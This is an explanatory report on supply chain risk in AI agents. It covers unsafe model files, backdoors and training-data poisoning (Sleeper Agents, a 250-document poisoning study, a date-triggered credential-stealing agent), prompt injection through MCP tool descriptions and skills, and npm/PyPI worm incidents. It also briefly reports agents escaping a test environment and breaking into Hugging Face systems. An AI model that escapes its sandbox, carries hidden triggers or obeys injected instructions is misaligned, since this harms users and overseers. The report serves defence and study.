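# Supply chain risk in AI agents and the secure development practices that address it

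## What an AI agent is built from and whom it depends on

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with some permissions of its own. A coding agent, for instance, can read a bug report, edit the source files, run the tests and submit the change. The organisation that runs an agent usually writes little of it. Others train the model, maintain the software around it, operate the services it calls and write some of the instructions it follows, and many of them can change their part after the agent goes into use. These parts and the routes by which they arrive make up the agent's supply chain. Supply chain risk is the chance that harm enters through any of them.

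Supply chain risk is older than AI, because programmers have built software from other people's code for decades and attackers have learned to target the suppliers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) both publish secure development practices, which are routines for choosing, checking, building and updating software so that fewer flaws and tampered parts reach its users. Both have extended their advice to AI. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities as one of its ten agent risks.

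### A coding assistant and its parts

A company might give its developers a coding assistant that runs on each developer's laptop, reads and edits the company's source code, runs terminal commands and holds an access token for the company's code repository. The company might write only the configuration and a short system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every session) and get the rest of the assistant from outside.

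| Part | Who makes it | Who can change it | When it loads | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | An AI developer | The developer, or anyone who controls its registry account, until the company saves its own copy | When the assistant starts | Nothing by itself once loaded, but its output drives every tool call |
| Fine-tuned adapter | An independent programmer | That programmer, or anyone who takes over the account | With the model | The same as the model |
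| Agent framework | An open-source project | Its maintainers, and those of every package it needs | At installation and at each start | Files, network and credentials on the laptop |
| Local MCP server | A volunteer | The volunteer, through new releases, and the maintainers of its dependencies | As a separate program when the assistant starts | Whatever the developer's own account can open |
| Remote MCP server | The vendor of the company's issue tracker | The vendor, at any time | Over the network, when the assistant connects | The issue tracker, anything the assistant sends it, and the model's input |
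| Three public skills | Three authors on a skill registry | Those authors, through updates | Names and descriptions at the start, the rest on demand | Whatever the assistant can reach |

The model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) for anyone to download and run. The adapter is a much smaller file of extra weights, trained on top of the model to improve its handling of the company's main programming language. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Once loaded, neither the model nor the adapter can open a file or send a message by itself, but they determine which tool the assistant calls and with what arguments, so a fault in either can affect anything the tools can reach.

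The agent framework is the program that passes text to the model and executes the calls the model produces. It comes as a package, a reusable unit of ordinary software, from PyPI, the registry for Python. A registry is a public site where people find and install parts, and the company got its weights and skills from registries too. The framework needs other packages to run, and those packages need others in turn. All of these are the framework's dependencies. According to Chu (2026) in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, an agent framework usually depends on dozens of Python packages. By choosing the framework, the company also came to rely on the maintainers of all its dependencies.

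An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The company's local server searches files and runs tests. Most users run local servers under their own accounts, according to a post on den.dev, so these servers can open anything the users can. The remote server runs on the vendor's machines, so the vendor can replace its software without changing a file on any laptop.

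Each server sends the assistant a list of its tools, each with a tool description that explains to the model what the tool does. The Model Context Protocol specification defines this field as human-readable, but it serves mainly as input to the model. The description of the issue tracker's search tool, for example, is in the assistant's input before the developer types anything.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The company installed one for reviewing code, one for database changes and one for writing release notes. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes how skills load. The name and description of every installed skill enter the system prompt at startup. The model reads the full instruction file only when a task seems to call for it, opens further files as needed, and can run a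 bundled script without reading it. A developer who checks only the main file before installing a skill may therefore miss other instructions and scripts that the assistant later uses.

### How a supply chain attack works

In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises a supplier, and the victim installs the compromised product through a channel it trusts. An attacker who wants the company's source code could do this instead of trying to break into the company's network.

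Suppose the agent framework depends, directly or indirectly, on a small package maintained by one person. An attacker steals the maintainer's password and publishes a new version with a few extra lines that copy credentials. PyPI lists this version as the latest release, so the installer fetches it automatically the next time the company sets up a laptop. The package has the right name and comes from the right site, and nobody at the company has done anything unusual. Everyone else who updates the package that week also gets the malicious code.

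Attackers can get in through stolen accounts. Chu also lists typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that a developer might type by mistake, and draws a comparison with SolarWinds, whose customers installed a tampered update of its network management software in 2020. Skills are distributed in similar ways. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) models their supply chain as authors, registries, the developers or agents who install them and the environments in which they run. The major community marketplaces for skills require no security review before publication, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), and attackers have already exploited this on ClawHub, a public skill registry.

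Defenders of ordinary software use a few kinds of record to notice when a component has been switched. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Had the company pinned the small package above, its installer would have stayed with the old version. A signature is cryptographic proof that a given key or identity approved a file and that the file has not changed since. If the model's developer signs its releases, the company can check that the weights it downloaded are the ones the developer approved. Provenance is a record of where a component came from and how it was built. For the adapter, that would include the base model, the training data and the person who ran the training. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components. The assistant's would include the framework and every package it depends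 on. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and related components.

These records let the company establish which part it has, who approved it and whether it has changed, but they don't show that the part is harmless. Establishing even this much is harder with an agent. Chu proposes a bill of materials for agents that would list an MCP server's name, version, hash, permissions, signature and last security review, along with a hash of the system prompt. No ratified standard supports this proposal, and the company cannot compute a hash for the remote server because it never holds a copy of that program. At most, it can take a fingerprint of the tool list that the server sends and compare it with the previous day's.

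### What agents change

Most of these records are based on the assumptions that the dangerous part of a product is its code and that somebody can list the product's parts before it runs. Both assumptions are less reliable for agents, and a mistake can also do more harm.

Text can act as code in an AI agent because the language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of a web page as one stream, and any of it can steer the model's next action. In an ordinary program, by contrast, a help page has no effect on what the program does. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow instructions its user did not give. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that instructs the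 screening model to approve it. In the coding assistant, a bug report could contain such a line. He contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing the input in a form that the database treats only as data. Language models have no equivalent boundary because they only predict the next piece of text from the text so far. He thinks there may never be a complete fix and advises developers to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

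So a part that contains no code can be dangerous. If the issue tracker's vendor, or an intruder in its systems, rewrites the description of the search tool, the assistant may behave differently even though no code or version number has changed. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that conventional supply chain tools do not check these descriptions. A tool's description can also affect how the agent uses other tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server of their own. The tool descriptions on the malicious server were enough to make the agent expose messages from the trusted one.

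Malicious skills are harder to defend against. A bug report should contain only data, so a model trained to ignore instructions inside data has some chance of resisting one hidden there. A skill consists of instructions that the company wants the model to follow, so even a system that perfectly separated instructions from data would treat a malicious skill as trusted.

An agent can also acquire parts while it runs, after any review at build time, when developers assemble and test a product. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SOK*, a preprint that reviews earlier work, imagine an agent that books a trip to Berlin. It searches the web for hotels, reads a blog post that promises a corporate discount through an outside service, then downloads and runs the Python library that the post suggests. No reviewer could have listed the post or the library beforehand. Traditional software also loads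 plug-ins and calls remote services, so Yang and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe its dependencies as declared and verified before deployment. But an agent's choice of parts can depend on whatever the model has just read, and an SBOM drawn up at build time cannot cover that.

The coding assistant can take in new components in several ways while it is in use. It may install a package to make a failing test pass. Models sometimes invent plausible package names, and Yang and colleagues describe how attackers can register those names in advance. The MCP specification allows a server's tool list to change over time, and the NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or data access without further approval. *SkillGate* (2026) lists a server's reply as one of the routes by which a whole skill can arrive. An installed skill may also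 direct the agent to run a script that downloads more code, and pinning the skill's folder keeps the script from changing but not the code it downloads. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* proposes that a component between the agent and its tools look up a verdict on the agent's provenance before letting a request through, though the control system it describes does not yet do this.

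However it gets in, a malicious part inherits the agent's permissions and credentials. Code in an ordinary package has long been able to do whatever the program containing it can do. Agents often have wider access, because people connect them to several systems at once, and now even a part made only of text can use that access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's, which delays detection. Security engineers call such an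 agent a confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that acts for someone with few.

The company's release-notes skill is the equivalent low-risk part. Its task requires only the project's history, yet its instructions reach a model that can run commands and use the repository token. The potential damage depends partly on what that token can access. The NSA notes that users of GitHub's MCP server grant blanket access, so tools may read and write across both private and public repositories. Asking a person to confirm each action would help, and the Model Context Protocol specification requires the user's explicit consent before an application invokes any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how one approval at installation gives a skill's instructions lasting trust, without the confirmation for each action that an MCP application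 may require.

### Malicious, compromised and vulnerable parts

A part can be dangerous because of its maker's intent, because of somebody else's interference, or by accident.

A malicious part is harmful by design. For example, someone might publish an MCP server that copies the name, description and tools of a company's local server, and wait for a developer to install the wrong one. A compromised part was legitimate until an attacker altered it or something it depends on. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists both, and notes that a legitimate server can become harmful through its dependencies while its own code stays the same. A vulnerable part was made in good faith and has not been tampered with, but it has a flaw that attackers can exploit. The NSA cites MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, which accepted unverified input and so let attackers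 run their own code by sending it crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-49596).

Pinning a part to one version protects against a compromised update, but not against a part that was already malicious when the company pinned it. To guard against that, somebody has to read the code and the text, or have good reason to trust the author. Pinning can do harm when the part is vulnerable. A laptop pinned to a version of MCP Inspector before 0.14.1 keeps the flaw until somebody updates the pinned version.

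The categories can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) observes that an attacker may poison a skill before publication or change it silently through an update. A user who receives a bad update cannot easily know whether a thief sent it or the author had planned it from the start. The server in the WhatsApp demonstration was malicious throughout, but it advertised a benign description at installation and switched to a harmful one only after its second use. A developer who read the description at installation would have found nothing wrong, though a client that had pinned it could have caught the change.

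## Third-party models: unsafe files and hidden behaviour

When the coding assistant starts, it loads the open-weight model and the adapter, both from outside the company. Either can do harm in two ways. The file may run code on the laptop while it loads. Even a file that loads safely may contain weights that produce harmful output, perhaps only under a condition that no tester thought to try. A company can remove much of the risk of code running during loading by choosing a safer file format, but it has no dependable test for harmful weights.

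### Files that run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the format includes instructions that look up a function by name and call it. Model files normally use these instructions to recreate arrays of numbers, but an attacker can use them to start another program, which runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. On a developer's laptop, that program could read the access token for the company's code repository.

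Hugging Face, a public registry for models and datasets, developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loader copies the weights into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. If a model comes in both formats, the company should use the safetensors version. For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has a restricted loading mode that calls only functions on an approved list. This mode has been the default since version 2.6.

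Other formats have also had problems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two Python libraries, that let a model file run code during loading. Users also can't reliably tell what a file contains from its extension. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner for model files, lists 13 extensions that files containing pickle data may have.

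Registries can scan uploads, but Hugging Face is the only major one with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Its pickle scanner checks the instructions in each file against lists of permitted and dangerous ones, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025). Researchers have found numerous malicious repositories on Hugging Face that used pickle files. But a list of dangerous functions covers only those that somebody has thought of. *DITTO* describes seven malicious test files that got past existing scanners and still ran when loaded. Because the files were built to evade detection, the experiment shows that the scanners have gaps but doesn't measure how often they miss real malware. A clean scan is still weaker protection than a file format that cannot call functions.

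A model's repository often contains files other than weights, so an attacker may not need to tamper with the weights. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Somebody then set up a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run a start-up script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script appeared to load a model while it fetched a program that stole passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

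HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, found the malicious code on 7 May 2026. By the time Hugging Face disabled the repository, it had reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count therefore does not show how many people ran the script, and HiddenLayer gives no number of victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats HiddenLayer's figures without independent confirmation. The figures do show that popularity on a registry is poor evidence of safety, since an attacker can fake it within a day.

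Safetensors would not have helped anyone who followed the instructions, because the danger was in an ordinary script. Pinning the repository would not have helped much either, because the script took its commands from an outside website. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. It advises anyone who ran these files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. A company can avoid most of this risk by downloading only the weight files and the settings it needs, and by reading any script before running it.

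### Names that change hands

The fake Privacy Filter fooled only people who overlooked the account name, but an attacker can sometimes obtain the right name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) gives the invented example of DentalAI/toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, a stranger can register the name and upload a different model under the old title. Any program that still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry will then download the stranger's model.

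Requests for a deleted model fail until somebody reuses its name, which gives users a chance to notice. If DentalAI first transfers the model to another organisation, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and their owners have no reason to update them. If DentalAI later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the same requests reach the attacker's model without causing an error.

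Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models still listed as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running it, which was isolated and had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. A similar test succeeded on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. They also report that thousands of open-source projects contain model names that someone could reuse. Neither that figure nor their two demonstrations measures how often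 criminals use the method.

A simple remedy, relayed in OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, is to pin each model to a specific commit and keep a copy in a trusted location. A commit is one recorded state of a repository, identified by a hash. A stranger who recreates DentalAI's repository cannot give different files the same hash, so a pinned download would fail instead of fetching the wrong model. If the company kept its own copy, it would not need the download.

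An intruder in the registry's own systems would not need anyone's account name to tamper with a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cyber security evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications hosted on the site. The company verified that its container images and published packages were clean. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had published malicious datasets and used a public dataset repository to store private data. They also altered a private source code repository, but the change never reached a release. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to evaluation tasks in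 five datasets. Finding no evidence of tampering with hosted models is weaker assurance than the check Hugging Face reported for its packages. A user who had saved a model's hash before July could use it to check whether that model had been changed.

### What a signature proves

A saved hash cannot tell the company whether its first download was the right file. The developer's signature can.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has produced a common tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), a post by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, announced the first full version in April 2025. The tool accepts models of any format and size. The developer's computer calculates a hash for each file in the model and signs the list of hashes. The user's computer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the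 list and checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer. According to OpenSSF, the signer can use either an ordinary pair of cryptographic keys or a service called Sigstore, which ties the signature to an account with a login provider. With Sigstore, the user has to specify which identity to expect, as the project's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

That last step matters because whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with a signature that was valid for their own identity. The check would have failed only for a user who required OpenAI's signature. Requiring the original owner's signature would also expose a reused name, because registering DentalAI on Hugging Face does not give the new owner the old DentalAI's signing key.

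Signing also helps only if developers sign their models and users check the signatures. HiddenLayer, which helped to build the tool, says that NVIDIA's model catalogue has adopted the standard. But many people download modified copies of a model, such as versions compressed to run on a laptop. Compression changes the files, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and the user must trust whoever made the copy. Five of the six other repositories that HiddenLayer found had names containing GGUF, a format commonly used for such copies. The company's adapter raises the same problem, because the model developer's signature doesn't cover a file that an independent programmer trained later.

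A successful signature check confirms that a model's files are the ones the signer approved, but the signer may not know everything the weights can do. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the result when it describes a successful check as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also works towards tamper-proof records about models. A signed record of the training data would give a user more information, but like the build provenance of a software package, it could be accurate even if the product is harmful. For example, an honest developer could train a model on poisoned text, notice nothing unusual and sign the model.

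### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Without the trigger, the model acts normally and does well on the usual tests. The backdoor is in the model's weights, which are numbers and not code, so a backdoored model can arrive in a safetensors file and pass every scan for malicious code.

In the best-known early work, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared, such as the current year in the system prompt, and then to act harmfully. They then applied the methods that developers use to make models safe. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive further training on good examples, training on human preferences and even training against attacks designed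 to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases the last method taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem better. The researchers fully controlled the training, so the experiment did not establish that an outsider could plant such a backdoor.

An outsider would have to plant hidden behaviour through the training data, much of which developers collect from the public web, where anybody can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of that data, and the largest models train on so much text that even a tiny percentage would be impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

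They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. A token is a word or a piece of one. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

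The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and by the end of training the successful attacks had produced rises of more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. On these results, an attacker targeting a larger model needs roughly the same number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training text, and has more web text in which to plant them.

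Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. In one, they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Another is directly relevant to the company's adapter because it tested fine-tuning, the extra training that adjusts a finished model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests.

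These results don't show that 250 web pages could make the company's assistant steal its source code. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and the experiments did not include a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action through its tools. The largest model was also small compared with current commercial systems. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor learned from web text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Developers also filter web text for quality, and a filter might well catch documents that end in gibberish. Still, a model isn't necessarily safe just because an attacker could have written only a tiny part of its training text.

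*SilentCall* (2026) tested the harmful action that the poisoning study left out by fine-tuning an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations. In each pair, the poisoned copy differed only in having a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. The trained agent made this call only when the date was in 2026. A company that had tested such a model in late 2025 would have seen nothing wrong and could have started losing credentials on 1 January. The attacker controlled the fine-tuning data, which a stranger with a few web pages would not, but the programmer who made the company's adapter does.

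### Searching for a backdoor

NIST's SP 800-218A recommends that organisations test acquired models for malicious content before use, but ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that models like those in *Sleeper Agents* pass standard safety evaluations. Several groups have therefore looked for methods that don't require guessing the trigger.

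One approach examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that scores each fine-tuned model and flags those above a threshold. In one experiment, the original version flagged all 50 backdoored models, but it also flagged two of six clean models because their training had made smaller adjustments at each step. After the researchers corrected for the size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones.

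Those figures are encouraging, but six clean models is a small sample. A test that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of clearing six in a row. The models were also small. Backdoored Qwen models scored closer to the threshold than backdoored models from the family used to develop the test, and a single clean model determined that threshold. The researchers' attempts to camouflage the backdoors did not lower the scores, but they never altered the layers where the test's signal is strongest, so an attacker who knew about the test might do better. A company whose supplier used an unfamiliar training method could also see the same kind of false alarm that the first version produced.

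Another approach is to check each input while the model is in use. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes such a check for diffusion language models, which fill in missing words across a text instead of writing from left to right. On models without a backdoor, it wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of clean prompts across eight settings, against a target of 5%. At those rates, an assistant handling 1,000 harmless prompts a day would raise 52 to 76 false alarms, and developers would probably soon start to ignore them. Most current coding assistants use models that write from left to right, for which the rates could be different.

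Some methods give a human reviewer clues about a model's hidden behaviour but don't confirm it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on backdoored models that other researchers had released. In a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* set-up, the trigger was the word "deployment" in a fixed format, and the method ranked phrases about deployment first. In another model, the trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role play as an archaic character. These results would have given a reviewer good reason to be suspicious, but none of the suggested prompts set off the backdoor.

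None of these methods would prove that the company's model or adapter is clean, but the company can limit what a backdoor could achieve. *SilentCall* discusses runtime guardrails such as LlamaFirewall and GuardAgent, which need neither the weights nor the training data. The agent in that experiment could steal credentials only by making a tool call. If the agent framework blocks unknown network addresses, or if the agent never holds a valuable credential, the theft fails even if nobody has found the backdoor. This protection is weaker when the harmful output looks like the agent's normal work. A coding assistant with a different backdoor could write a subtle security flaw into the company's product using only the tools it needs for its job, and the company would have to catch the flaw in code review.

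## Compromised software packages and the limits of provenance

Anyone who can publish a new version of a package that the coding assistant depends on can put code on the company's laptops. A registry identifies a publisher by a credential, usually a token, a long secret string that works in place of a password. Since September 2025, attackers have stolen these tokens from developers' machines and used them to publish malicious packages, which steal the tokens of whoever installs them.

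### The Shai-Hulud worms

Researchers call this malware Shai-Hulud. It is a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next by itself. TanStack, an open-source group that makes libraries for web applications, was among the victims in May 2026, and TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how that version worked. When a developer installed an infected package, a script ran during installation and collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then searched npm for other packages by the same maintainer and published a new version of each with the malware inside, so anyone who installed one of those could also spread the worm.

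A single stolen credential can affect many packages. On 19 May 2026, attackers took over two npm accounts and published malicious versions of 323 packages, according to Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP / Mini Shai-Hulud npm Campaign* (2026). VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket also counted 323 packages, with 639 malicious versions across them.

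The waves have varied in size and in how the attackers gained publishing access. The count for the first wave comes from *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* by GitHub, which owns npm. The later figures come from security vendors: Tenable's *FAQ About Sha1-Hulud 2.0* for November 2025, StepSecurity for April 2026, Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) for 11 May and Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) for June.

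| Wave | Packages | How the attackers could publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | More than 500 | Compromised maintainer accounts | GitHub |
| November 2025 | At least 800 | Compromised publisher accounts | Tenable |
| April 2026 | Several from SAP | A stolen npm token and a hijacked GitHub account | StepSecurity |
| 11 May 2026 | More than 170 on npm and PyPI, 42 of them from TanStack | For TanStack, a hijacked build | Tenable |
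| 19 May 2026 | 323 | Two hijacked npm accounts | Phoenix Security |
| 1 June 2026 | More than 30 from Red Hat | A hijacked GitHub account | Boost Security |

The June worm, Miasma, also stole credentials during installation. None of these figures shows how many people installed the malware. When TanStack published its account, it did not yet know how many downloads its malicious versions had received.

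The 11 May wave reached several suppliers of AI software. SC Media's *‘Mini’ Shai-Hulud attack compromises hundreds of npm, PyPI packages* names Mistral AI, which develops language models; Guardrails AI, which makes tools for checking model output; and UiPath, which sells automation software. Tenable reports that the worm also breached OpenAI and Mistral AI themselves. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

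### How attackers published two versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call models from many companies through the same interface. Agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency, so many people have it without choosing it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both contained code to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines.

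The attackers apparently got in through a security tool. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases its code, ran a vulnerability scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing to PyPI as permanent secrets. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, believe that a compromised release of Trivy read those credentials during a scan. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI. They never changed the source code on GitHub, so reviewing the repository would not have revealed the attack.

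Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. The attackers then compromised npm packages and another security scanner before LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, they published two malicious versions of telnyx, another PyPI package.

LiteLLM says the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI served the files, and because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, when all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700. Over the longer period, the rate is about 780 a minute. From this PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the latest one. LiteLLM's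 official Docker image, a ready-made copy of its gateway program, pinned its dependencies and was not affected.

### What a build attestation proves

The credential stolen from LiteLLM's pipeline would have worked from any computer until somebody revoked it. To limit this danger, npm has shortened the life of new tokens that can publish packages to at most 90 days, according to the OpenJS Foundation. A worm can still exploit these tokens because it uses each one as soon as it finds it.

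Trusted publishing removes the stored token altogether. GitHub (2025) introduced it on npm in July 2025, and PyPI has its own version, which LiteLLM has since adopted. On npm, a maintainer registers one workflow, a file of build steps in the project's GitHub repository, as the only permitted publisher. A release then works like this:

1. GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, starts the workflow on a temporary machine.
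2. GitHub issues the machine an identity token, which lasts a short time and contains the names of the repository, workflow and branch. These tokens follow a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC).
3. npm compares the token with the workflow that the maintainer registered. If they match, npm exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that can publish the package, as Datadog Security Labs explain.
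4. Sigstore, the signing service that some developers also use for models, accepts the identity token as well. It issues a certificate with which the workflow signs a record of the build.

The signed record, called an attestation, is a claim that a particular builder made a particular file from a particular source. For a package, it contains the file's hash, the repository and commit that supplied the code, and the service and workflow that ran the build. npm publishes it with the package, and a copy goes into a public log that nobody can edit undetected.

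Attestations protect users against impostors. A stranger can upload a package with a similar name, but cannot produce an attestation from the genuine project's repository. A missing attestation can also be a sign that someone uploaded a release with a stolen token. If LiteLLM had already used trusted publishing, its normal releases would have carried attestations, and a version uploaded from the attackers' own computer would have lacked one. Users would still have needed a tool that rejected the package because it had no attestation.

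An attestation's reliability depends on the builder. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) standard grades builders. Build Level 1 requires only that a record of the build exists. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot tamper with stored files that another will use, and a build's own steps cannot access the secrets used to sign the record.

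### A true attestation for malicious code

The attack on TanStack exploited the lack of isolation. At 10:49 UTC on 11 May 2026, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's repository, which anyone on GitHub can do. One of the project's workflows ran the code in each proposed change to measure its effect on the size of the software. TanStack had tried to restrict this workflow's permissions, but the restrictions did not cover the cache it shared with the release workflow. GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages in this cache to save time in later builds, and the attacker's code put tampered files there. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, leaving nothing for a reviewer to see.

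Nothing more happened until 19:15, when a maintainer's merge of an unrelated fix started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the tampered files, which took the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second merge set off the same sequence, and by 19:26 the two runs had released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

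Every package the malware published carried a valid attestation that named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. These details were accurate, because TanStack's workflow was running on GitHub's machine when the malware published the packages. The SLSA project (2026) points out that an attestation records what the build service observed, but cannot show whether the code that ran was the code the maintainers meant to run.

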